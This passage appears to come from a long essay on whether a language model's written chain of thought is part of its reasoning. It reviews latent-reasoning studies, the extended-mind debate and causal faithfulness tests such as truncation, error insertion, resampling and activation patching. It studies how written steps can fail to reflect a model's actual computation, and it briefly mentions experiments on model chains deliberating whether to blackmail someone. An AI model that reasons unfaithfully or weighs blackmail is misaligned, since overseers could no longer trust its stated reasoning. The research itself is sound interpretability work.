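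A July 2026 study of chess asks whether a model consults its continuous thoughts at all. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to explain and choose chess moves, then replaced the first two sections of its explanations with four continuous thoughts. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that depended only on the move. Kshirsagar replaced or removed the four vectors before and after this stage, and counted how many of the model's moves were legal in 100 positions:

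| What fills the four places | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48 | 58 |
| One average vector, the same for every position | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of matching size | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing, with the places removed | 44 | 57 |
| Padding | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

Random vectors contain no information about the board, and substituting them did no harm. The model's own vectors hardly contained any either, since they were almost identical from one board to the next. Kshirsagar concludes that the training improved the model's weights and did not teach it to use the vectors as a scratchpad. Zeros remove no more information than random vectors do, so the collapse with zeros more likely happened because the model had never received such an input.

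The study covers one model and one training run. The model played poorly, choosing the chess engine's top move in only 9% or 10% of positions, so there may have been little reasoning to find. Other evidence is mixed. Kshirsagar cites *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), which found that Coconut's vectors act as placeholders, and a study of Switch, a model that solves mathematics problems partly in vectors. Replacing Switch's vectors with random ones lowered its accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on problems it had previously solved, so their content made some difference.

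Multi-step reasoning therefore does not always require written tokens. They matter in standard transformers because only a token can return a result to the bottom layer. In a design like Coconut, the reasoning would run through states that nobody can read as text. Both designs give the model a place to store intermediate results, but the model may not use what it stores there.

### A checked proof and the search for it

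Levy and colleagues also distinguish a valid path to an answer from the computation that produced it. In the maze experiments, many correct paths came after invalid searches. The path and the computation can also differ when the written reasoning is valid. A recent mathematical proof, for example, is certainly valid but does not show how its discoverers found it.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

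Lean's check establishes that the conclusion follows from the axioms. Lean would accept the same file whether its author had worked forwards from known theorems, guessed the key idea and filled in the gaps, or tried thousands of approaches and deleted the failures. A 76,000-line version, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, appeared a few days later, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both versions prove the theorem without recording how the proof was found.

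The proof is strong evidence that Alpöge and Claude together could do original mathematics of the highest order. It does not show whether that ability came from Claude's written steps, its forward passes or Alpöge's guidance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's recollection that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". To learn more about Claude's part, researchers would need the chains of thought it wrote during the search, and would have to test which of those steps its later forward passes used.

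## The extended-mind argument applied to a model's own output

A written step can hold a result that later forward passes need, but it could still be an aid to the reasoning rather than part of it. Philosophers debated the same question about pencils, notebooks and computer screens before language models existed. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, gave the classic argument that such things can be parts of thinking, and it seems to fit a model that writes out steps to reach an answer.

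### Tetris, Scrabble and long multiplication

In the computer game Tetris, shapes fall down a screen and the player turns them to fit the gaps below. Clark and Chalmers imagine three players. The first turns each shape mentally to judge whether it will fit. The second can do the same or press a button that turns the shape on the screen. The third, in the future, has a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would call the first player's mental rotation thinking, and would probably say the same of the implant's rotation. The button does the same job as the implant, but outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers argue that we can't treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull, since whether that matters is the point in dispute.

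Real players do use the button to think. Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but only about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button. Players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, before they have decided where to put it.

Clark and Chalmers generalise from such cases. They argue that if part of the world does something we would readily call part of a cognitive process if it happened in the head, then it is part of a cognitive process. Philosophers call this the parity principle. It covers a Scrabble player who shuffles the tiles on the rack until a word appears, and a person who multiplies on paper, using the brain for some operations and the written marks for others.

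Clark and Chalmers also argue that a person and an object form one cognitive process when they affect each other and both play an active part in governing what the person does. Taking the object away makes the person less competent, just as removing part of the brain would.

Clark and Chalmers argue that an outside resource only has to be generally available when the person needs it. This is their reply to the objection that real thinking has to be portable, since a person can lose a pencil but carries a brain everywhere. They accept that reliability matters but point out that the brain also loses capacities temporarily, as when a person is asleep or drunk.

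### Otto's notebook

The second half of the paper extends the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and records what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

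They list the features that make the case convincing:

1. Constancy: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he finds there.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information earlier, which is why he wrote it down.

They are unsure about the last condition, because people may acquire some beliefs without being aware of it.

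A chain of thought is more like the Scrabble tiles than like Otto's notebook. When a model writes 47 × 6 = 282, it may use the result a few tokens later and then never again. We don't have to say that the model believed the result before writing it or goes on believing it afterwards. The argument for models therefore doesn't depend on the disputed questions of whether they have beliefs and whether those beliefs could exist anywhere except in the weights, as Gottlieb and colleagues maintain.

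### The argument for models, premise by premise

Applied to a model's own output, the argument goes like this:

1. The tokens play an active causal role in producing the answer.
2. Removing them makes the model less competent.
3. When parts interact and jointly govern behaviour in this way, they form a single cognitive process.
4. So any reasoning that takes place belongs to the network and the tokens together.

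The first premise holds for only some answers. Every token enters the next pass, but the network may barely use it. When He and colleagues erased the chain on long lists in the five-object task, their models' accuracy fell to chance, so those tokens clearly contributed to the answers. But a model that writes out the syllogism about *The Heron* might already have computed "yes" while processing the question.

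Plenty of evidence supports the second premise, but removing the tokens is a crude test because it takes away both their content and the extra positions they provide. Valmeekam and colleagues' small networks solved far more mazes after learning to write traces of the wrong maze than after learning to write no trace. Their competence therefore depended on writing traces, but evidently the traces didn't have to be of the right maze.

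Clark and Chalmers also describe a better test, in which we change what is outside the system and keep the inside the same. The system's behaviour may then change completely. For example, a Tetris player would misjudge the fit if someone secretly swapped the shape on the screen. The second premise should therefore require that changing a token's content changes the answer accordingly.

The third premise has a gap when we apply it to models. Clark and Chalmers start with a person, who obviously thinks, and ask how far the thinking extends. Sceptics about language models deny that the network reasons at all, so here the argument can't start from an agreed thinker. Coupling might show that the network and its tokens form one process, but whether that process is reasoning depends on the standards that Boghossian, Shea and others defend.

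Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) suggest in *ChatGPT, extended* that readers who dislike calling a language model cognitive can speak of extended computation instead, and that this makes little difference to the rest of the argument.

The parity principle is also easier to apply to computation. Bai and colleagues' multiplication model stores the products of digit pairs in its activations and retrieves them later. Suppose another model writes the same products as tokens and retrieves those. If the products in activations are part of the first model's calculation, it would be odd to deny that the products in tokens are part of the second's.

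### Whether a model endorses its own text

A chain of thought can meet Otto's first two conditions fairly easily, at least while the model is working on one answer. The tokens are part of the input to every later pass, and attention can reach any of them within that pass. But the model may not use all the tokens it can reach. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, cite evidence that models reliably miss facts in the middle of long texts. A chain may also disappear once the answer is complete, whereas Otto keeps his notebook for years.

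Automatic endorsement looks like a bigger problem. According to the philosophers Adams and Aizawa in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Clark later added the condition that retrieved information should not usually face critical scrutiny. Reasoning models often write "wait" and reject a line they have just written, which seems to violate this condition.

But the condition makes more sense for beliefs than for steps in a process. If Otto doubted most of his entries, we would hesitate to say that he believed them. A Scrabble player doesn't endorse each arrangement of tiles, and most of the arrangements aren't words, but they still help the player find one. Similarly, a person who corrects a wrong digit in a sum on paper has still used that digit in the calculation.

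A model that writes 272 for 47 × 6, checks it and replaces it with 282 has not endorsed 272, but it has used the written line as input to the check. Self-correction therefore counts against treating a chain of thought as a store of beliefs, but not against treating it as part of a process. If the model had ignored the line altogether, that would count against the process view too.

The fourth condition raises the question of tampering. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and they give no definite answer. Researchers tamper with a model's working in a similar way when they change a carry from 1 to 0 partway through. On a strict reading, the 0 is not the model's own step, because the model never produced it. But if later passes use the 0 in their calculations, the experiment shows that the written carry plays a role in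 the process, whoever wrote it.

### Coupling and constitution

In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) accept the parity principle but reject the extended mind. They agree that the skull is not an important boundary in itself. Digestion, they point out, can happen outside the body, as when spiders inject their prey with enzymes and then suck out the partly digested contents. They write that thinking could also have happened outside the body, but that it in fact takes place in the brain.

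Adams and Aizawa's main complaint is that being connected to a process doesn't make something part of it. In their later paper, they joke that on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerve cells connect to muscles and make them contract, but they are not part of the muscles. Adams and Aizawa call inferring membership from connection the coupling-constitution fallacy. They say we need a theory of what makes a process cognitive in order to avoid it.

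They propose that cognitive processes must involve states whose meaning does not come from convention, and must work by the right kinds of causal mechanism. The Tetris button meets neither requirement. The shapes on the screen are the pieces the player has to fit together and don't represent anything, and the circuit that turns them works quite differently from the brain.

Under the second requirement, a language model might not reason even if all its steps took place inside the network. Adams and Aizawa argue that a computer searching millions of chess positions does not do the same kind of thing as a grandmaster who considers a few. They also deny that a program could think by looking up replies in a list of every possible conversation.

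Their objection has less force against the narrower claim that the written steps are part of a calculation. Column addition includes writing or remembering a carry, so a description that omits the carry isn't a description of column addition. By contrast, we can describe how a muscle contracts without treating the nerve cell as part of the muscle. If a model's later passes use the written 1 as a carry, that 1 is part of the addition. Coupling cannot establish whether the addition is also reasoning.

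Menary (2010), in *The Extended Mind*, placed Adams and Aizawa's later paper next to Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. Clark (2006) attributes much of the dispute to "mutual failures of communication". He argues that Adams and Aizawa's positive account of cognition counts against extended minds only when combined with implausible extra claims.

Adams and Aizawa also quote Clark's earlier answer that Otto's notebook and Inga's brain may differ greatly in physical detail, but a more general science of storing, transforming and retrieving information might cover both. They respond that DVD players and digital cameras also process information, in ways quite unlike the brain, and that Clark has only pointed to a possibility. This possibility is less remote for language models, because computer scientists can already describe an arithmetic product in an activation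 vector and one in a token as parts of the same calculation.

### Derived meaning

The other requirement is that the symbols have meaning that does not depend on convention. The numeral 282 stands for a number only because people have agreed to use it that way. Adams and Aizawa say that such marks have derived meaning, whereas a brain state can be a thought about a cat without anyone agreeing that it should be. They conclude that Otto's notes cannot be beliefs. The same objection would apply to the tokens in a chain of thought.

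Clark answered with an example that takes place entirely in the head. Someone solving a problem about sets may imagine two overlapping circles. The overlap stands for the members the sets share by convention, yet imagining the circles is surely part of the person's thinking. So a cognitive process can apparently include items with conventional meanings.

Adams and Aizawa think he has confused circles on paper with a mental image of circles. The convention gives the drawing its meaning, but the image may get its meaning in some other way. Perhaps nobody would ever have had that image without the convention, but they regard this as a fact about history, like the fact that nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented the car.

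This reply may help the defender of written steps. A model writes "1" for a carry because it learned human conventions from human text. That too could be a fact about history, while the token's role in the model's calculation depends on what later passes do with it. A clearer example is a model that writes "river" for the order E C A B D. No human convention gives "river" that meaning, but the model's training could, by making later passes treat the word as that order.

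Adams and Aizawa mention Fred Dretske's theory of meaning, which holds that a state means whatever it has the function of indicating within the system. On this theory, a token might have a meaning for the model as well as the one readers give it. Adams and Aizawa could insist that only the network's internal response to the token has this kind of meaning. But they admit that it is unclear how much of a cognitive process must have non-derived meaning, and that parts of it might work like punctuation marks. Derived meaning alone is therefore a weak reason to exclude the tokens.

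### Depending on an aid without including it

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, distinguishes extended cognition, in which outside objects are parts of thinking, from embedded cognition, in which thinking depends heavily on objects that remain outside it. He argues that if both accounts explain the same facts, we should prefer the embedded one because it departs less from what we already accept.

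He warns against assuming that whatever we need to know about to understand an event must be part of that event. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, we need to know about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

Rupert also finds a dilemma in Otto's conditions. Anyone with a telephone can call directory assistance, and will usually accept the number the operator gives. By the first three conditions, Otto would believe the correct number of every listed person, including people he has never heard of. The fourth condition rules this out, because he never consciously accepted those numbers. But conscious acceptance happens inside the person, so requiring it gives internal processes a special status after all and makes the notebook look more like a tool.

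Rupert's last argument is that external stores don't behave like human memory. In conversation, people keep track of what everyone has said. Someone who tried to do this on paper, constantly writing and flipping through pages, would ruin the conversation. Rupert concludes that scientists studying memory need to distinguish internal from external storage.

On an embedded account of language models, the network does any reasoning there is and uses its text as a tool. A person with a notebook is obviously the thinker, because they have aims and memories even without it. But the network carries nothing about the problem from one pass to the next except what the tokens determine. Its access to its text also differs from a person flipping through pages. Within a single pass, attention retrieves information about tokens the model wrote in the same way as it does for words in the question.

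Both accounts predict that altering a written result that the network uses will alter the answer, so no experiment on a chain of thought could decide between them. The choice also matters less than it seems for the dispute about single passes. Rupert writes that on the embedded view, we can understand a person's thinking only by considering how the person exploits the surroundings. For a model, this would mean studying how its passes exploit the text. Someone who looked only at a single pass would miss this, whether or not the text is strictly part of the reasoning.

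### Whether the tokens were ever outside

Clark and Chalmers needed an argument because paper and screens are outside the body. A language model has no skin or skull, so we first have to say what the model is. The same word can refer to at least three systems:

| System | What it produces | Where it can keep an intermediate result | How the result returns to the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network alone | Scores for the next token | In its activations, during one pass | Higher layers can use it |
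| The network with its generation loop | A complete answer | In the tokens, while it writes the answer | Every later pass receives it as input |
| The network and loop with tools and files | A complete answer, and changes to files or other programs | In a file or database, for as long as that exists | The model or the surrounding software has to fetch it |

When people say that R1 solved a competition problem, they mean the network with its generation loop, since the network alone never gives an answer longer than one token. The sceptic's conclusion that language models don't reason is presumably also about the systems that people use and researchers test. Those systems normally work by generating tokens and reading them back, so the tokens are already part of them and we don't need an argument for extending the system to include them.

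One could object that the loop is trivial software and that the company trained only the network. Tokens are also easy to separate from the model that wrote them. If one model writes the first two lines of a multiplication and another finishes it, it is natural to say that neither model did the whole calculation. Usually, though, the same network writes every line and reads it back.

The model starts from the user's question and produces the written steps as it reasons. The question is therefore no more part of its reasoning than an exam question is part of a student's, even though it is in the same sequence of tokens as the steps and attention processes both in the same way.

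Adams and Aizawa accept that being located in the brain does not make something cognitive. Thinking depends on the blood in a person's brain, for example, but the blood is not a step in any inference. Similarly, treating the whole loop, including the tokens, as one system answers the objection that the tokens are external, but it does not show that they take part in the reasoning.

### Inner speech

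If the tokens are internal, the closest human comparison may be the silent self-talk that often accompanies hard thinking. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner proposes that a language model could serve as the inner speech of a larger artificial mind, with separate parts for functions such as perception and memory. He draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that children first talk themselves through difficult tasks aloud and later do so silently. A child learning to tie shoelaces might recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to remember the order of the steps. Buckner suggests that a model could similarly use its own text as a memory for planning and for criticising its earlier output.

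Inner speech uses words with conventional meanings, yet nobody concludes from this that it is outside the mind. Adams and Aizawa would presumably reply, as they did about the circles, that a word differs from a mental representation of it. The comparison is also limited because some people report almost no inner speech. In a study Buckner cites, these people did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words but not significantly worse at switching between tasks. He concludes that talking to oneself is one of several ways of thinking. A model might likewise reason in words on one problem and inside its forward passes on another.

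Buckner is also cautious about what the words contribute. He cites the finding that models trained to write meaningless filler can solve problems they otherwise could not, and suggests that a person's "um" might have a similar use. If so, inner speech could help by giving the mind more time, whatever the words mean. He leaves open whether artificial inner speech can count as steps in reasoning without other modules to monitor and direct it. His doubts are mainly about systems like GPT-3, which had no training in checking their own work. Reasoning models do much of this checking in the chain, though the same network writes both the steps and the checks.

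### Databases and files

The extended-mind argument is more useful for the largest system in the table, because its database is separate from the network. Smart and colleagues built a test case called Digital Andy, a version of ChatGPT that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into short passages and put them in a database. When a user asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt. A GPT model then writes the answer.

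Digital Andy's database clearly resembles Otto's notebook, but they found two problems with the comparison. First, the GPT model's training had already covered a good deal about Clark, so it could answer some of the questions without the database. They compare this to giving Inga a notebook when her memory is fine. If she acts on what the notebook contains, they see no reason to treat her differently from Otto. Likewise, a person who could work out 777 × 999 mentally may still do it on paper. But if Inga reads the notebook and then relies on her memory anyway, the notebook is not part of her belief. Similarly, the database extends Digital Andy only if the model uses its passages.

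The second problem is that Otto decides when to open his notebook, whereas the app searches the database before the GPT model receives anything. Mainly for this reason, Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though they say the three of them differ on how much weight to give the point. They are more optimistic about models that can initiate their own searches.

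A chain of thought does better in this respect, because the network's own forward passes determine what the text contains. The network has no control over whether it reads the text, but Inga doesn't choose to have a memory either.

Khan and Lipizzi turn Otto's first two conditions into a question of speed. A store can serve as working memory, they propose, only if using it takes little time compared with a single step of reasoning. If memory may take up a share *β* of the total time, each step takes *r* seconds and each lookup *c* seconds, then the number of lookups a model can afford per step is

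*f* = *β* ÷ (1 − *β*) × *r* ÷ *c*

If an agent can spend 10% of each one-second step on lookups, it can make about 953 lookups per step with a store running inside its own program. With a cloud database it can make 0.36, or roughly one every three steps. In one experiment, an agent had a fixed amount of time to check whether it had already taken an action. It repeated none of 12 actions with the fast store, but repeated 7.2 on average with a delay of 110 milliseconds per lookup.

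In another experiment, a fast store was not enough. Agents saved up to 17 items in it but read from it only once per run, retrieving at most eight. In the version without a duplicate filter, every fact they failed to recall was in the store. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that endorsement depends on how the loop is set up. Their best example is software that consults the store before every action, whatever the model does.

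This conflicts with the conclusion of Smart and colleagues, who count retrieval by outside software against Digital Andy. The two papers partly concern different systems. If the question is whether the network has an extended memory, it matters that the network did not initiate the retrieval. If the question is whether the whole agent has one, the software is part of the agent and its lookups count. Khan and Lipizzi concede to Adams and Aizawa that no measurement of speed or reliability could prove that a store is part of a mind. They claim only that the store can fill the same role as the text that researchers already call a model's working memory.

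### A store that the model bypasses

*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026), a study of how agents find information in files, provides the clearest demonstration of use. An agent searching *N* pages without an index may need to read all of them. With a tree-shaped index, the number of reads grows only with the logarithm of *N*. When the older model GPT-4o-mini had to find one of 500 random codes spread over 50 pages, it typically read 21 pages without an index and one page with it.

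Mainen then shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages. Accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, well below the model's accuracy without any index. This is much better evidence than removing the index would have been, because it shows that the model was following the index's contents.

The results were different when the pages held encyclopedia entries on topics the model already knew. With 200 entries and a two-level index, accuracy was 27%. In 73% of the trials, the model used up its allowance of 100,000 tokens, and it typically read no pages. Mainen attributes this to the model producing plausible answers from its training instead of looking them up. Mainen argues that a model that does this is not an extended cognitive system, even though it has a well-organised store available.

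Familiar content can't be the whole explanation, because the model gave the right answer in every trial with a one-level index to the same number of entries. It seems to have bypassed the store only when the topics were familiar and the lookup took an extra stage. Mainen did not repeat the encyclopedia test with the newer GPT-5.4, which made no errors on the random codes. Still, the condition does not depend on how often this happens, because a store that the model bypasses does not extend anything.

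The same condition applies to a chain of thought, and reasoning models sometimes bypass their written steps. Suppose a model works out 1,692 while reading the question, then writes three lines of multiplication that later passes don't use. Those lines are inside the generation loop and don't need to be fetched from a database, but the model didn't use them to get its answer.

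## How to test whether a written step causes the answer

Written steps that a model bypassed look the same as steps it needed. Researchers can tell them apart only by changing the text or something inside the network and observing what happens to the answer. Each method can mislead, so it helps to work out first how a model that uses its steps should respond to such changes.

### Two causal structures

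Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, describe the possibilities as causal structures. In a causal chain, the question leads the model to write the steps, and the steps lead it to the answer:

question → steps → answer

In a common-cause structure, the question produces the steps and the answer separately:

steps ← question → answer

According to Bao and colleagues, a model with the common-cause structure is explaining an answer it already has rather than reasoning its way to one.

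Suppose a prompt contains these facts, among others:

The teacher of Alba is Borin.

The neighbour of Borin is Cass.

The employer of Cass is Dunn.

The employer of Esk is Fenn.

The question is who employs the neighbour of Alba's teacher. The model writes "Step 1: Borin", "Step 2: Cass" and "Step 3: Dunn", then answers "Dunn". To find out which structure it has, we can change Cass to Esk in step 2, delete everything after it and let the model continue. We can also do the reverse, changing the fact about Borin's neighbour in the prompt but leaving step 2 as it was. The two structures predict opposite results:

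| Change | Answer in a causal chain | Answer with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 names Esk, but the facts still name Cass | Fenn | Dunn |
| The facts name Esk, but step 2 still names Cass | Dunn | Fenn |

Bao and colleagues altered either the chain of thought or the question in GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and found that the effect of each change depended on the task. On school word problems, replacing the numbers in the chain with random ones cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while adding a wrong suggestion to the question ("I think the correct answer is...") made no difference. On sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, random digits in the chain hardly affected accuracy, but the wrong suggestion cut it from 78.2% to 22.8%.

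Many models combine the two structures, so the question affects the answer both directly and through the steps. On the lookup, such a model might sometimes answer "Fenn" and sometimes "Dunn". Tests of causal dependence therefore usually produce a rate rather than a yes or no.

### Necessity, sufficiency and use

A step is necessary if the model would not have reached its answer without it. It is sufficient if the model reaches the answer with that step in place, whatever the earlier steps contain. The 2025 paper *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* formalizes both properties. A model uses a step for its stated content if changing that content changes the answer to the one the new content implies.

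"Step 2: Cass" is not necessary if the model would look up Borin's neighbour again when the line is missing, but the model may still use the line when it is there. Step 2 is sufficient if the model answers "Dunn" even when step 1 is garbled, since the last lookup needs only the name Cass. A step can also be necessary without containing any useful content. For example, a row of dots is necessary if the model needs the extra token positions.

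A written step is part of the reasoning only if the model uses it, and this is harder to show than that editing the step has some effect. If changing Cass to Esk makes the model answer "Gorm", a name from an unrelated fact, the edit has disrupted the computation, but the model may not have used the name Esk at all. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay* (2026) even reports that a Gemma model became more accurate on a logic benchmark when its chain was corrupted. In the most informative tests, the experimenter therefore predicts the new answer in advance.

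### Cutting the chain short

Many current tests go back to work by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, where its chains averaged four sentences. In their truncation test, they cut each chain after every sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. The model's answers with and without the chain differed more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

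A truncation test shows when a model can give its final answer, but not how it would normally have reached it. If the model answers "Dunn" after step 1, it may have found all three names while reading the prompt. Or having to answer immediately may have made it do the remaining lookups in one pass, when it would otherwise have relied on the steps it wrote. Researchers now apply the test to much longer chains. For example, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) that reasoning models often keep writing after the answer has settled, without changing its probability.

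### Inserting errors

Lanham and colleagues also had a second model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then let the first model continue. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%. That was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. The first model had evidently used the false figure, but the researchers counted any change of answer, whether or not it followed from the mistake.

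An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have noticed the error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, separated these cases in a test of Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. They used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of continuations with each outcome:

| Questions | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
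|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

A language model labelled most of the outcomes, and whether it labelled a recovery as ignoring the error or correcting it depended heavily on its instructions. Across four versions of the instructions, the share of recoveries labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The share of all cases that ended in a wrong answer did not depend on the instructions. It rose with the task's difficulty for the tested model, even when the type of error stayed the same. Changed numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school word problems and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from the hard set.

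Jia and Mu conclude that a chain is decorative on easy tasks and "load-bearing" on hard ones. Their evidence is weaker for the easy tasks. Given a false number in the chain, a model may go back to the question for the right one without saying so, even if it would have used a correct written number. The test measures how a model handles a step that conflicts with the question, which is not quite the same as how it handles its own steps.

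The position of the answer can also distort the results. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models completed solutions to school word problems. Most of the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of these solutions lowered the accuracy of a small Qwen model by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. When correct working ended in a wrong answer line, models with 7 billion parameters nearly always gave a wrong answer, but a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time.

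A smaller model that is given a finished solution may copy its last line, even if it would need the earlier steps to produce that line itself. Garcia recommends three controls: testing the model on the question alone, checking where the solution states the answer, and corrupting every part of the solution, not just one.

### Rewording the steps

A paraphrase test rewords a step but keeps its meaning. Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, then let the original model continue. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the benefit of the chain probably did not come from a code hidden in the choice of words. If a model used "river" to stand for a particular ordering of five objects, for example, changing the word to "stream" might destroy that information.

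A chain of thought that has no effect on the answer would also pass this test, because the answer depends on neither its wording nor its meaning. Passing is informative only if changing the chain's meaning changes the answer.

### Resampling a sentence

In the tests so far, researchers or a second model wrote the altered text. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) let the model write its own alternatives. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain. These 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

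For each sentence *S*, the researchers returned to the point just before it and had the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence different in meaning from *S*, and compared their final answers with those from 100 continuations that included *S*:

importance of *S* = D(answers without *S* ‖ answers with *S*)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose we classify answers only as right or wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time with the sentence and 50% without it, the sentence's importance is about 0.51. If the figures are 53% and 50%, it is about 0.002.

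One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 becomes 110 without a leading zero, so the correct answer is 19. The model initially headed towards 20, and its chance of finishing with the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer misses this rise, because the model has stated the right method but has not yet done the calculation.

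Across the 20 chains, sentences stating a plan or expressing doubt had more influence than those containing recalled facts or calculations, although calculations were the most common type. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

A step can score low on importance even when later passes use its result. If the model is about to write "Step 2: Cass", nearly all 100 continuations will name Cass again, leaving too few alternatives to compare for a meaningful score. Resampling is good at finding the points where a chain could have gone another way, but it can't reliably detect whether later passes use a result that the model was bound to write.

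Models can also restore a deleted idea later in the chain, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer reappeared. They also compared two ways of inserting a thought, such as a doubt, into chains about whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the decision, but sentences the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail altogether. Tests that use handwritten text may therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its chain.

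### Blocking attention and removing a step from the weights

Bogdan and colleagues also left the text unchanged but blocked every later token from attending to a chosen sentence, then measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. This comes closer to testing whether later tokens use the sentence directly, but the remaining text may repeat the blocked result, and the network was never trained with attention to one sentence blocked. The results agreed only modestly with those from resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

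The difference between direct and indirect effects matters for whole chains too. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested R1, which writes a long chain of thought followed by a shorter worked solution. R1's accuracy on addition problems was normally 99.6%. It was 99.4% when they put random content into the long chain and kept the solution, but 27.8% when they put random content into the solution and kept the long chain. The long chain had little direct effect on the answer here, but it normally helps to produce the solution, and the experiment blocked that indirect effect by holding the solution fixed.

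Researchers can also change the network's weights to make it less likely to write a particular step. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this and measured how the model's confidence in an answer changed, given only the text before that step. They wanted to keep the model from compensating for the change in a new continuation. But since the step is absent from the text, the method tests whether the answer depends on the computation behind the step, not on the written tokens. A model that found Cass internally and never read the line it wrote could still score highly.

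### Patching a stated step

Activation patching can target the written step more directly. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used it in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (September 2026) on lookups like the one about Alba, with two to six hops. They wrote 250 problems with invented names so the models could not rely on memory. For every step, they made a second version of the prompt where changing one fact led to a different name. The original prompt also contained the facts needed to continue from that name, so each change had a predictable answer.

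In the example, the researchers would first run the model on a prompt in which Borin's neighbour is Esk, and save its activations where it writes "Esk" in step 2. They would then run it on the original prompt and, at "Cass" in step 2, replace the activations at one layer with the saved ones. The text would still read "Cass", so if the model answered "Fenn", its answer depended on what the network represented at that step.

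They applied this method to problems that the models had solved in the required format, which were 224 of the 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with patches at layer 8 of 36:

| Change | Answers that moved to the predicted alternative |
|---|---|
| Editing the text of the step | 88.2% |
| Patching the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
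| Patching the stated step | 76.9% |
| Patching a random position | 11.3% |
| Patching after the model has answered | 0% |

Patching a stated step worked nearly as often as patching the fact it came from. The controls make an accidental effect unlikely. When the patch inserted a name from a different problem, which had no facts to continue from, the model gave that name in only 1% to 15% of cases. Patches stopped working by layer 20, which suggests that later passes take the content of a step from the lower and middle layers.

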